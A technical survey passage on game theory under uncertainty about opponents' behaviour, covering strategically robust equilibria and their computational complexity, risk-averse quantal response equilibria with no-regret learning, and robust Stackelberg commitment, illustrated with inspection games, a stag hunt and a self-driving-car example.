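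Uncertainty about behaviour can also push players in the opposite direction from uncertainty about payoffs. In the inspection game, uncertain costs raised the probability of an inspection from 0.6 to 0.8 and of shirking from 1/3 to 0.4. If instead the costs are known, the employee's work is worth more to the employer than the wage, and each player guards against a shift of 0.1 in the other's behaviour, both probabilities fall. The employee fears more inspections and so is indifferent at an inspection probability of 0.5. The employer fears more shirking and so is indifferent at a shirking probability of 0.23.

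Lanzetti and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter at the side of a road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the car maintains its speed and the family crosses, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which the car maintains its speed and the family waits, and one in which the car stops and the family crosses. It also has a mixed equilibrium. With total variation as the distance, the equilibria change with $\rho$ as follows.

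| $\rho$ | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

If there is a 3% chance that the family crosses, a car that maintains its speed has an expected loss of 1.5 from collisions alone, which is enough to make it slow down. If both sides use security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. The outcome in which the car decelerates and the family waits is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of security strategies. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate, though they offer no data on drivers. A better argument for this outcome is that a wide range of $\rho$ leads to it, so nobody has to know $\rho$ precisely.

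### A linear complementarity problem for two players

To find an equilibrium, one writes down the optimality conditions of both players' LPs and solves them together. The multipliers of player 1's constraints turn out to be the adversary's transport plan $\gamma$. With $z_k = \sum_j \gamma_{jk}$ and $\sum_k \gamma_{jk} = y_j$, the conditions for player 1 are

$$x_i \ge 0,\quad u - \sum_k a_{ik} z_k \ge 0,$$

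$$\lambda \ge 0,\quad \rho - \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\gamma_{jk} \ge 0,$$

$$\gamma_{jk} \ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_{ik}x_i + \lambda d_{jk} - \xi_j \ge 0,$$

and in each pair at least one member is zero. The first line is the ordinary Nash condition, except that player 1 responds to the worst strategy $z$ instead of $y$. The second requires the adversary to stay within the budget, and to use all of it if a larger one would do more damage. The third allows the adversary to move probability only along the most damaging routes.

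Player 2 has the same conditions with the roles reversed. No two unknowns multiply each other, so the whole system is an LCP. The payoffs are fixed here, and $y$ only limits how much probability the adversary can move from each column. When payoffs were known only within a linked set, the adversary's payoffs were unknowns that multiplied $y$.

With three or more players, the probability that the others play a particular combination of actions is the product of their separate probabilities. This product replaces $y_j$, and the system becomes a multilinear complementarity problem, as it does for ordinary Nash equilibria.

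### Why the problem is in PPAD

The usual proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD starts from a function that Nash used in 1951. It raises the probability of every action that would earn more than the player's current strategy, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If no single action would earn any player more, the function leaves the strategies unchanged, and they form an equilibrium. For worst-case players, a mixed strategy can earn more even when no single action does, as in matching pennies, so the function may leave strategies unchanged that are not an equilibrium.

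Lanzetti and colleagues therefore go by way of concave games. They make the price $\lambda$ part of player 1's strategy and give player 1 the payoff

$$\sum_j y_j \min_k \Bigl(\sum_i a_{ik}x_i + \lambda d_{jk}\Bigr) - \rho\lambda ,$$

which is concave in $(x, \lambda)$ because a minimum of linear functions is concave. The strategy set also has to be bounded. If no payoff exceeds $C$ in absolute value, player 1 can always guarantee at least $-C$. At price $\lambda$ the floor is at most $C - \rho\lambda$, since the adversary may leave all probability where it is. So the best price is never above $2C/\rho$. The robust game has become an ordinary concave game in which each player chooses one additional number.

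Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* that finding an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. Equilibria of such games exist by Kakutani's theorem, which concerns maps that send each point to a convex set of points and guarantees that some point lies in its own set. Here the set contains the players' best responses. The paper turns this theorem into a PPAD problem.

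1. A computer needs a description of each convex set. Listing the corners is hopeless for most sets, so Papadimitriou and colleagues use a circuit that takes a point and either confirms that it is in the set or returns a hyperplane that separates it from the set, up to a small error. The ellipsoid algorithm can optimise over a set that it knows only in this way.
2. Best responses can jump. In matching pennies, player 1 switches from always tails to always heads as soon as the probability of heads passes 1/2. Subtracting a small quadratic penalty from each payoff makes the best response unique and gradual. With the penalty $0.05\,t^2$, where $t$ again runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), player 1 moves steadily from tails to heads as the probability of heads rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The penalty changes no payoff by more than 0.05, and a smaller one does less harm.
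3. Each point gets a colour that depends on the direction from it to the nearest point of its own set. If one divides the space finely into small simplices, which generalise triangles, Sperner's lemma guarantees that some simplex has a corner of every colour. There the directions conflict, so the points barely move and an approximate equilibrium is nearby. Finding a simplex of this kind is a PPAD problem.

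To apply the theorem, Lanzetti and colleagues must describe the payoffs by circuits that add, take minima and multiply by constants. Their payoff also multiplies $y_j$ by a minimum, which such a circuit can only approximate. The approximation works because the payoff doesn't change too steeply. They also drop each player's last probability, because the theorem needs a full-dimensional set and probabilities that sum to 1 don't form one. The result is an approximate equilibrium of the concave game. Discarding the prices leaves strategies from which no player can raise their guaranteed payoff by more than ε. The proof works for any number of players.

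Papadimitriou and colleagues also show that the problem stays PPAD-hard when the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and each variable has its own interval. In these games every player always has exactly one best response. So although the penalty in the second step also makes best responses unique, it doesn't make equilibria easy to find.

### Exact equilibria

For two players one can prove more. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, use the fact that PPAD consists of the problems whose solutions are exact fixed points of circuits that multiply only by constants. They construct a component for such circuits that solves any linear program, and also quadratic ones. Its output is guaranteed to be correct at the circuit's fixed points, which is sufficient here. One can then write each player's best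 response as an optimisation problem, use one component per player, and feed the outputs back into the inputs, so that a fixed point of the circuit is an equilibrium.

Their method requires a circuit of this kind to compute the gradient of each player's payoff. The concave game above does not meet this requirement because of the products with $y_j$. The LP with the variables $\xi_j$ does, because the gradient of its objective contains only the entries of $y$ and the constant $-\rho$, and its constraints never change. So a two-player game with rational payoffs, distances and $\rho$ always has a rational strategically robust equilibrium, and finding it exactly is in PPAD. By contrast, the game between vendors with unknown weather had only an irrational equilibrium. With three or more players, the gradient contains products of different players' probabilities, and exact equilibria can be irrational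 even at $\rho = 0$.

### What "no additional computational cost" means

Lanzetti and colleagues write that strategically robust equilibria come "at no additional computational cost compared to Nash equilibria". Their proof concerns the complexity class, which ignores polynomial increases in problem size, and here the increase is large. With 100 actions per player, the linear complementarity problem for a Nash equilibrium has 200 either-or pairs. The one for a robust equilibrium has 20,202, mostly because it needs a multiplier for every pair of the opponent's actions, or 10,000 per player. The finite games in their experiments have at most four actions per player.

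Much of the increase disappears when all actions are at distance 1. An adversary who moves probability then always moves it to the worst column, so one number $v$ for that column's payoff replaces most of the constraints:

$$\xi_j \le \sum_i a_{ij}x_i,\qquad \xi_j \le v + \lambda,\qquad v \le \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \quad\text{for every } j .$$

With 100 actions, that is 300 constraints per player instead of 10,000, and the LCP has 802 pairs. The problem grows much faster with more players. If four players have ten actions each, there are 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions for each player. The formulation then has a million multipliers per player, one for each pair of combinations, although each player's payoff table has only 10,000 entries.

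Lanzetti and colleagues don't prove that a particular algorithm solves the linear complementarity problem (LCP). They use PATH, a general-purpose solver for complementarity problems, which found the equilibria in their examples. Lemke's algorithm follows a path of pivots much as Lemke-Howson does, but on some LCPs the path goes off to infinity along a *secondary ray* without reaching a solution. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that almost every new equilibrium problem written as an LCP has needed its own proof that this can't happen.

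An older proof is enough for this problem. In a *bilinear game*, each of two players picks a point from a polytope, and each payoff is linear in either player's variables when the other's are fixed. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues trace the PPAD result for these games to a 1996 paper by Daphne Koller and colleagues, which used Lemke's algorithm. The robust problem becomes a bilinear game if player 1's strategy is the triple $(x, \lambda, \xi)$, because the payoff $\sum_j y_j\xi_j - \rho\lambda$ is linear in the triple and in $y$. The triples form a polytope once we bound $\lambda$ and $\xi$. Lemke's algorithm therefore reaches an equilibrium, though its path can be exponentially long, as it can when $\rho = 0$.

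The problem's difficulty depends on $\rho$. If $\rho$ is part of the input, the problem is PPAD-complete, because $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary Nash equilibria. If $\rho$ is at least the largest distance between two actions, the ambiguity set contains every strategy, so each player solves one LP. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness may make equilibria easier to compute, but they leave open how hard the problem is when $\rho$ is between 0 and that distance.

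The argument that linked robust equilibria under uncertain payoffs to approximate Nash equilibria closes part of that gap. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and all actions are at distance 1, a shift of $\rho$ changes any expected payoff by at most $\rho$, so a strategically robust equilibrium is a $\rho$-approximate Nash equilibrium. In the free-rider game at $\rho = 0.2$, for instance, the regret is $0.8 - 0.64 = 0.16$. Finding a strategically robust equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard if $\rho$ shrinks polynomially as the game grows. If $\rho$ is a small enough constant, the problem takes at least quasi-polynomial time under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, as it does with uncertain payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed $\rho$ below 0.309 would improve on the best known guarantee for approximate Nash equilibria. The argument gives no evidence of hardness for larger constants,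 and it is not known whether any fixed positive $\rho$ makes the problem PPAD-hard.

### Zero-sum games stay easy

Uncertainty about payoffs can make zero-sum games PPAD-hard to solve, but uncertainty about the opponent's behaviour doesn't. Lanzetti and colleagues remark that in a two-player zero-sum game the strategically robust equilibria are the Nash equilibria, whatever $\rho$ is. To prove this, let $v$ be the value of the game, the payoff that player 1's security strategy guarantees.

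Suppose first that $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium. Then $x$ guarantees $v$ against every opponent strategy, including those in the ambiguity set. Any other $x'$ earns at most $v$ against $y$, so it cannot guarantee more than $v$. Hence $x$ is a robust best response, and the same argument applies to $y$.

Now suppose that $(x, y)$ is a strategically robust equilibrium with $\rho > 0$. Player 1 could have used a security strategy, so $x$ guarantees at least $v$ over $\mathcal B_\rho(y)$, and in particular $x^\top A y \ge v$. Player 2 could also have used a security strategy, so player 1 gets at most $v$ against $y$ from any strategy in the ambiguity set around $x$. Hence $x^\top A y = v$. For any other strategy $x'$, the ambiguity set around $x$ also contains a strategy a small step from $x$ towards $x'$. If $x'$ gave player 1 more than $v$ against $y$, so would this nearby strategy, which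 is impossible. Player 1 therefore can't gain by switching, and by the same argument neither can player 2.

The second half of the proof holds only if both players are cautious. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 guards against shifts of 0.1 and player 2 doesn't guard against any. If player 1 mixes evenly, every strategy is a best response for player 2, including showing heads with probability 0.55. Mixing evenly is player 1's robust best response to that strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get a higher expected payoff against that strategy by always showing heads. An LP still finds an equilibrium of such a game, since the first half of the proof holds for any radii.

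### Several opponents, together or separately

With two or more opponents, one has to decide whether they deviate independently or together. For example, a manufacturer might lose money only if both of its suppliers fail. If it expects each to fail independently with probability 0.1, it expects both to fail with probability 0.01.

Suppose two suppliers are each estimated to fail independently with probability 0.1. If each estimate may be off by 0.1 separately, each supplier fails with probability 0.2 in the worst case, and both fail with probability 0.04. Lanzetti and colleagues instead build the ambiguity set around the joint distribution of the suppliers' behaviour. If a total of 0.1 of the joint probability may shift, all of it can go to the outcome in which both fail, raising that outcome's probability from 0.01 to 0.11. The joint set allows for a strike or storm that stops both suppliers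 at once, but it is more pessimistic when no such common cause exists.

The joint set also keeps the inner problem an LP, with one probability for each combination of the opponents' actions. If the opponents deviate independently, the adversary picks the strategies $z$ and $w$ of players 2 and 3 separately, and player 1's payoff is

$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ijk}\, x_i\, z_j\, w_k .$$

This is multilinear, meaning it is linear in $z$ for fixed $w$ and in $w$ for fixed $z$, but not in both at once. The LP dual therefore no longer applies, and improving $z$ and $w$ in turn can stop short of the optimum. Suppose the manufacturer expects no failures, and each failure probability can be as high as 0.1. If both are 0, raising only one does no damage, but raising both to 0.1 causes a double failure with probability 0.01.

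Ganzfried's definition for three or more players, in which player 1 is the cautious one, does not guarantee player 1 the equilibrium payoff against the worst the opponents could do. The adversarial version of each opponent minimises player 1's payoff while taking the other opponents' strategies as given, so two adversaries who could hurt player 1 only by acting together may fail to do so in equilibrium.

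## Risk-averse players who choose with noise

Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that guarding against changes in the opponents' strategies may make equilibria easier to compute. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) proved such a result in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* for players who dislike risk and choose with some noise. If both tendencies are strong enough, simple learning procedures find an equilibrium of any finite game, whatever its payoffs.

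### Noisy choices

A *quantal response* is a rule for choosing actions that makes better actions more likely but none certain. The best-known one is the logit rule, which picks action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\alpha}$, where $u_i$ is the action's expected payoff and $\alpha > 0$ is the amount of noise. If two actions have expected payoffs of 1 and 0, the player picks the better one 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player's strategy is a quantal response to the others'.

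A logit player behaves exactly like one who maximises $x^\top A y - \alpha\,\nu(x)$, where $\nu(x) = \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$ is the entropy regulariser discussed earlier for uncertain payoffs. Other convex functions $\nu$ give other quantal responses. One example is the *log barrier*, $\nu(x) = -\sum_i \ln x_i$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

Noise alone doesn't make equilibria easy to find in every game. For any fixed $\alpha$, multiplying all payoffs by a large enough constant makes the noise negligible, so the players end up near a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that existing methods for quantal response equilibria need an amount of noise that depends on the game.

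### Risk aversion as an adversary who pays

A *convex risk measure* assigns a number to an uncertain payoff $X$, with higher numbers for worse prospects. It has three properties:

- If $X$ never pays more than $Y$, then $X$ is at least as risky as $Y$.
- Adding a certain amount $m$ to the payoff lowers the risk by $m$.
- A blend of two payoffs is at most as risky as the same blend of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

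Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved that every such measure is a worst case in disguise. Some adversary may replace the true probabilities with others, but has to pay a penalty that depends on the replacement. In a game, the probabilities are the opponent's strategy $y$, so player 1 values a strategy $x$ at

$$\min_z \Bigl\{\, x^\top A z + \frac{1}{\tau_1} D(z, y) \Bigr\} .$$

The penalty $D(z,y)$ is zero at $z = y$ and grows as $z$ moves away. A larger $\tau_1$ penalizes the adversary's changes less, which makes the player more risk-averse. An ambiguity set is the extreme case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

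If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_j z_j \ln(z_j/y_j)$, the minimum has a closed form, the *entropic risk*. Let $c = A^\top x$ be player 1's expected payoffs against each column. The adversary picks $z_j$ proportional to $y_j e^{-\tau_1 c_j}$, and the value is $-\frac{1}{\tau_1}\ln \sum_j y_j e^{-\tau_1 c_j}$. In the earlier example, the opponent's actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give player 1 payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, or 6.2 on average. At $\tau_1 = 0.1$, the adversary changes the probabilities to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34. This lowers the expected payoff to 4.52, and the divergence penalty adds 0.84, so player 1 values the prospect at 5.36. At $\tau_1 = 1$, the value falls to 1.58.

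Player 1 is averse only to the opponent's randomness. Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou showed that if players also dislike the randomness of their own strategies, a game may have no equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues also analyse a version with a separate adversary for each of player 1's actions, in which the player can rank actions one by one. Their inequality implies that the single-adversary version assigns every strategy equal or lower risk, because it accounts for hedging across actions, although they call that version more conservative.

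Risk aversion alone doesn't make equilibria easy to compute either, since a player with a tiny $\tau$ is almost a Nash player. It can even let both players of a zero-sum game gain from the same change, which can't happen when both are risk-neutral. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit if their coins match and nothing otherwise, player 2 shows heads 30% of the time, and $\tau_1 = 10$. If player 1 moves from 20% heads to 40%, the expected payment falls from 0.62 to 0.54, which is better for player 2. But player 1 also gains, because they are now better hedged and value the game at 0.49 instead of 0.32.

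In a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium* (RQE), each player maximises the risk-adjusted value minus the noise term, given the other's strategy. For player 1 the objective is

$$\min_z \Bigl\{\, x^\top A z + \frac{1}{\tau_1} D(z, y) \Bigr\} - \alpha_1 \nu(x) .$$

This is concave in $x$, so an RQE always exists.

### Four players who learn

The algorithm for two players turns the imaginary adversaries into real ones.

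1. Player 1 gets an adversary who chooses a distribution $z$ over player 2's actions. Player 2 gets one who chooses a distribution $w$ over player 1's actions.
2. Player 1 receives $x^\top A z + \frac{1}{\tau_1}D(z,y) - \alpha_1\nu(x)$, and player 1's adversary tries to make this as small as possible. Player 2 and the other adversary do the same with $B$, $w$, $\tau_2$ and $\alpha_2$.
3. All four play many rounds, each using a *no-regret* method. Such a method earns, on average over the rounds, almost as much as the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. One example is to move the strategy a small step each round in the direction that would have raised the payoff.
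4. The output is the average of $x$ and the average of $y$ over all rounds.

If the four strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, then $x$ is best against $z$ while $z$ is the worst case for $x$, and $(x, y)$ is an RQE. But no-regret play generally doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard result that play has no regret exactly when the distribution of play over the rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging such an equilibrium did not produce a Nash equilibrium in the zero-sum version of the stag hunt, but it does in the enlarged game if the players are noisy and risk-averse enough.

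### The condition, and why the payoffs drop out

Take entropic risk and the log barrier. Give player 1's adversary a bonus of $\frac{1}{\tau_1}\nu(y)$. The adversary can't influence $y$, so the bonus changes nobody's behaviour. Player 1's payoff plus the adversary's is then

$$\frac{1}{\tau_1}\nu(y) - \alpha_1\nu(x),$$

because whatever player 1 gains from $x^\top A z$, the adversary loses. The payoff matrix has disappeared. For player 2's pair the sum is $\frac{1}{\tau_2}\nu(x) - \alpha_2\nu(y)$. Multiply the first sum by some $c > 0$ and add the second:

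$$-\Bigl(c\,\alpha_1 - \frac{1}{\tau_2}\Bigr)\nu(x) \;-\; \Bigl(\alpha_2 - \frac{c}{\tau_1}\Bigr)\nu(y) .$$

If neither bracket is negative, this weighted total is concave, so its value at the players' average strategies is at least its average value during play.

Each of the four, however, earned at least as much during play as they would if everyone used their average strategies. Player 1 has no regret, so they did at least as well as they would have by always playing the average $x$. That payoff is convex in the others' strategies, so its average over play is at least its value at their average strategies. The same argument works for the adversary because the bonus makes the adversary's payoff convex in $y$. The two facts can both hold only if each of the four earns exactly the same either way. The average strategies are then a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game.

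A suitable $c$ has to lie between $1/(\alpha_1\tau_2)$ and $\alpha_2\tau_1$. One exists exactly when

$$\alpha_1\tau_1 \cdot \alpha_2\tau_2 \;\ge\; 1 .$$

Multiplying every payoff by 10 is equivalent to dividing the noise by 10 and multiplying the risk aversion by 10, so the product $\alpha\tau$ stays the same. This is why a condition that does not depend on the payoffs is possible.

If the inequality is strict, the equilibrium is also unique. If there were two different equilibria, a coin toss between them would be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and averaging it would strictly raise the total, which the argument rules out.

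The theorem covers only some pairs of penalty and noise. Mazumdar and colleagues get the same inequality for logit responses if the penalty is the reversed divergence, $\sum_j y_j \ln(y_j/z_j)$. The theorem doesn't cover entropic risk with logit responses, perhaps the most natural pair, because no fixed multiple of the entropy function makes the adversary's payoff convex for every $y$. It also doesn't cover penalties with a kink, such as total variation distance. It therefore doesn't settle how hard Lanzetti and colleagues' equilibria are to find.

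The requirement grows with the number of players. Each player's noise must be at least the sum of $1/\tau_j$ over all the other players, so ten identical players need $\alpha\tau \ge 9$.

### The stag hunt with noisy, cautious hunters

Suppose both hunters have the same $\alpha$ and $\tau$, with entropic risk and the log barrier. If each hunts stag with probability $p$, a hunter's adversary lowers the partner's probability to

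$$z = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{8\tau p}},$$

and $p$ is an equilibrium if

$$8z - 1 + \alpha\Bigl(\frac1p - \frac{1}{1-p}\Bigr) = 0 .$$

The first part, $8z - 1$, is the advantage of stag over hare against the altered partner. The second part pulls the hunter towards an even mix. The condition for the algorithm is $\alpha\tau \ge 1$.

| Noise $\alpha$ | Risk aversion $\tau$ | Equilibrium probability of stag |
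|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0.01, 0.12 or 0.999 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The first row has three equilibria, each close to one of the three Nash equilibria. In the second row, slightly more noise removes two of them, so the condition isn't necessary for a unique equilibrium. But if all payoffs were ten times as large, noise of 0.05 would leave three equilibria again.

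The last four rows all satisfy $\alpha\tau = 1$. With little noise, the hunters are so cautious that they play close to the security strategy, hare, while with a lot of noise they choose each action about half the time. The profitable equilibrium in which both almost always hunt stag no longer exists. At $\alpha = \tau = 1$, a hunter whose partner hunts stag 40% of the time plans as if the partner did so only 2.6% of the time.

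The condition is on the product over both players, so one player's parameters can compensate for the other's. If player 1 has $\alpha_1 = \tau_1 = 0.1$ and player 2 has $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\tau_2 = 100$, the product is still 1. Player 1, who is close to a Nash player, hunts stag 90% of the time, and player 2 does so 38% of the time.

### Comparison with laboratory play

Mazumdar and colleagues asked whether real people are noisy and cautious enough for the condition to hold. They took 13 two-by-two games that economists had run as laboratory experiments, twelve from Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura (2008) and one from Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey (2003). All are variations on matching pennies. The 2003 game has these payoffs:

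| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

The game's Nash equilibrium is nearly an even mix, with Up played 53% of the time and Left 47%. But Up and Left are much safer than the other actions, so risk-averse players lean towards them. When payoffs are measured in hundreds and both players have $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2$, values that just satisfy the condition, the RQE has Up at 70% and Left at 75%.

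For each game, Mazumdar and colleagues looked for values of the noise and risk-aversion parameters at which the RQE matches people's average strategies to within 1%. They ran projected gradient descent for 10,000 steps on the four-player game and found such values inside the tractable region for all 13 games. They also cite Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's finding that neither noise nor risk aversion alone explains how people play, and that models with both predict best.

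The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a two-by-two game provides only two average frequencies to reproduce. The model has four parameters, which Mazumdar and colleagues chose separately for each game. They didn't test whether parameters from one game predict play in another. The algorithm's output also varied by about 2% across roughly 20 runs, which is more than the 1% accuracy they report.

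### What the players give up

An RQE is not a Nash equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't make Nash equilibria any easier to find. One can put a number on the difference. With $n$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, entropic risk and the log barrier, a player's ordinary regret in an RQE is at most

$$\alpha(n-1) + \frac{\tau}{8} .$$

The first term bounds the loss from noise, and the second bounds the loss from caution. The condition requires $\alpha\tau \ge 1$ for at least one player, and for that player the bound is at least $\sqrt{(n-1)/2}$. With three or more actions, this is at least 1, which is already the maximum possible regret. So wherever the algorithm is guaranteed to work, this bound does not show how close the result is to a Nash equilibrium.

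When both parameters are small, however, the bound is small and an RQE is an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the hardness results for approximate equilibria apply to finding one. The tractable region is far from these hard cases, and the theorem does not cover the parameters in between.

Mazumdar and colleagues reply that a Nash equilibrium is often the wrong target, because people don't play it and learning algorithms don't reliably reach it. The usual easy-to-compute substitute, a coarse correlated equilibrium, needs a mediator. A game can also have many such equilibria, and some use actions that are always worse than another action. In an RQE, each player chooses independently and has their own reason for the choice. That is a fair defence of RQE for predicting human behaviour or for designing artificial agents whose noise and caution can be set. It doesn't help someone who needs to know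 what fully rational players would do.

### Games with many stages

Backward induction also finds an RQE of a Markov game with a fixed number of stages. The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, which matters because the payoffs of the matrix game at each state change as the computation proceeds. The condition also stays the same if the players are averse to the randomness of the next state, under any convex risk measure.

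Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a grid in which two agents walk beside a cliff to reach their goals and are more likely to slip when they are near each other. With one choice of parameters, agent 2 reached its goal while agent 1 waited for the path to clear. When agent 2 was more risk-averse, it stayed away from the cliff and never reached its goal.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extended the approach to games without a last stage, where even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute. They use *monotonicity*, a condition on how the four players' payoff gradients change together, which again depends only on the noise and risk aversion. When it holds strongly, the equilibrium is unique, and a change of $\Delta$ in the payoffs moves it by at most

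$$\frac{2\,(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})}{\mu}\,\Delta ,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions and $\mu$ measures the strength of the monotonicity. Nash equilibria have no such bound, since a tiny change in one payoff can switch a player from one action to another. This stability lets a learning algorithm converge while its payoff estimates are still changing, provided that the players discount the future heavily enough. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) pursues the same goal with an algorithm that learns strategies and their values together.

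Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study games with too many states to list, in which a limited number of features describes each state. Their bound on the losses during learning depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The bound gets tighter as the noise falls, and more risk aversion makes the learner more tolerant of errors in solving each stage. In coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as Nash-based ones with their training partners and much better with unfamiliar partners.

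Mazumdar and colleagues' algorithm is still hard to use with many players, because each adversary chooses a distribution over all combinations of the other players' actions. Learning an unknown game also requires samples of every combination, as in the earlier algorithms for robust Markov games. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) point out these problems and propose a version for large populations.

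## Robust commitment and variance-averse players

Finding a Nash equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-hard, because every finite game has an equilibrium and anyone can check a proposed one quickly. Either condition can fail when players are cautious. A player who announces a strategy in advance and guards against careless replies always has a best strategy to announce, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given strategy is the best. Players who dislike variance may have no equilibrium. Both problems are NP-hard.

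### Announcing a strategy

In a *Stackelberg game* one player, the leader, commits to a mixed strategy. The other player, the follower, sees the probabilities but not the action drawn from them, and then replies. Suppose the employer in the inspection game can announce an inspection rate. As before, the wage is 15, effort costs 9 and an inspection costs 5. The employee's work is worth 30 to the employer.

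| | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 10, 6 | −5, 0 |
| **Don't** | 15, 6 | −15, 15 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the employer inspects at a rate of 0.6 and earns 5. If the employer announces an inspection rate of $p$, the employee earns 6 from working and $15(1-p)$ from shirking, so working is a best response when $p \ge 0.6$. The usual solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The employer then announces the same rate of 0.6 but earns 12, because the employee no longer shirks. In the Nash equilibrium the employee has to shirk sometimes, because otherwise the employer would stop inspecting.

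Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best commitment in polynomial time. For each follower action $j$, an LP finds the leader's best strategy among those to which $j$ is a best response:

$$\max_x \; \sum_i a_{ij} x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_{ij} x_i \ge \sum_i b_{ik} x_i \;\text{ for every } k,\quad x \ge 0,\;\; \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

The leader solves one LP per follower action and keeps the best result. In the inspection game, the LP for "work" maximises $15 - 5p$ subject to $p \ge 0.6$, which gives 12. The LP for "shirk" maximises $10p - 15$ subject to $p \le 0.6$, which gives −9.

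Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* merges these programs into a single LP. Its variables are the probabilities of each combination of actions, and its constraints require only that the follower has no reason to disobey a recommended action. These are the conditions for a correlated equilibrium without the leader's own incentive constraints, so the leader earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium.

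### A follower who replies almost optimally

At an inspection rate of 0.6, the employee is indifferent between working and shirking, but the employer earns −9 instead of 12 if the employee shirks. In general, a leader who wrongly counts on a favourable follower can lose arbitrarily much, as *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) points out. Exact ties are a minor difficulty, though, because the employer can make working strictly better for the employee by inspecting slightly more often. According to *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018), polynomial-time methods based on LPs exist for a single follower, whether ties are broken for or against the leader.

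A tiny margin does not protect against a follower who makes small mistakes. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all games, the leader's best commitment is safe from such mistakes if and only if it does not mix actions.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, therefore let the follower choose any action whose payoff is less than $\rho$ below the best. The leader plans for the worst of these near-best replies:

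$$\max_x \; \min_{j \in R_\rho(x)} \sum_i a_{ij} x_i, \qquad R_\rho(x) = \Bigl\{\, j : \sum_i b_{ij} x_i > \max_k \sum_i b_{ik} x_i - \rho \Bigr\} .$$

The radius $\rho$ is now measured in units of the follower's payoff. At $\rho = 1.5$, the employer can rule out shirking by inspecting at a rate $p$ high enough that $15(1-p) \le 4.5$. The best rate is 0.7, and the employer earns 11.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that, with the strict inequality in the definition, a best commitment exists in every game for every $\rho > 0$. If the follower could also choose actions exactly $\rho$ below the best, the employer would have no best commitment, because the rate would have to be above 0.7 and there is no lowest such rate.

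The definition doesn't depend on why the follower deviates. The follower may be careless or misjudge the leader's probabilities, or the leader may be wrong about the follower's payoffs. If each of the leader's estimates of those payoffs is off by at most $r$, the follower's true best response is at most $2r$ worse than the best response under the estimates, so a $\rho$ slightly larger than $2r$ covers this error.

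In the inspection game, caution lowers the employer's guaranteed payoff by $\rho/3$ as long as $\rho$ is at most 6. Beyond that, shirking is within $\rho$ of the best reply even if the employer always inspects, and the guarantee drops from 10 to −5, the payoff from the security strategy. The threshold of 6 is the game's *inducibility gap* $g$, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others. Always inspecting makes working better by 6, and never inspecting makes shirking better by 9, so $g$ is the smaller of the two.

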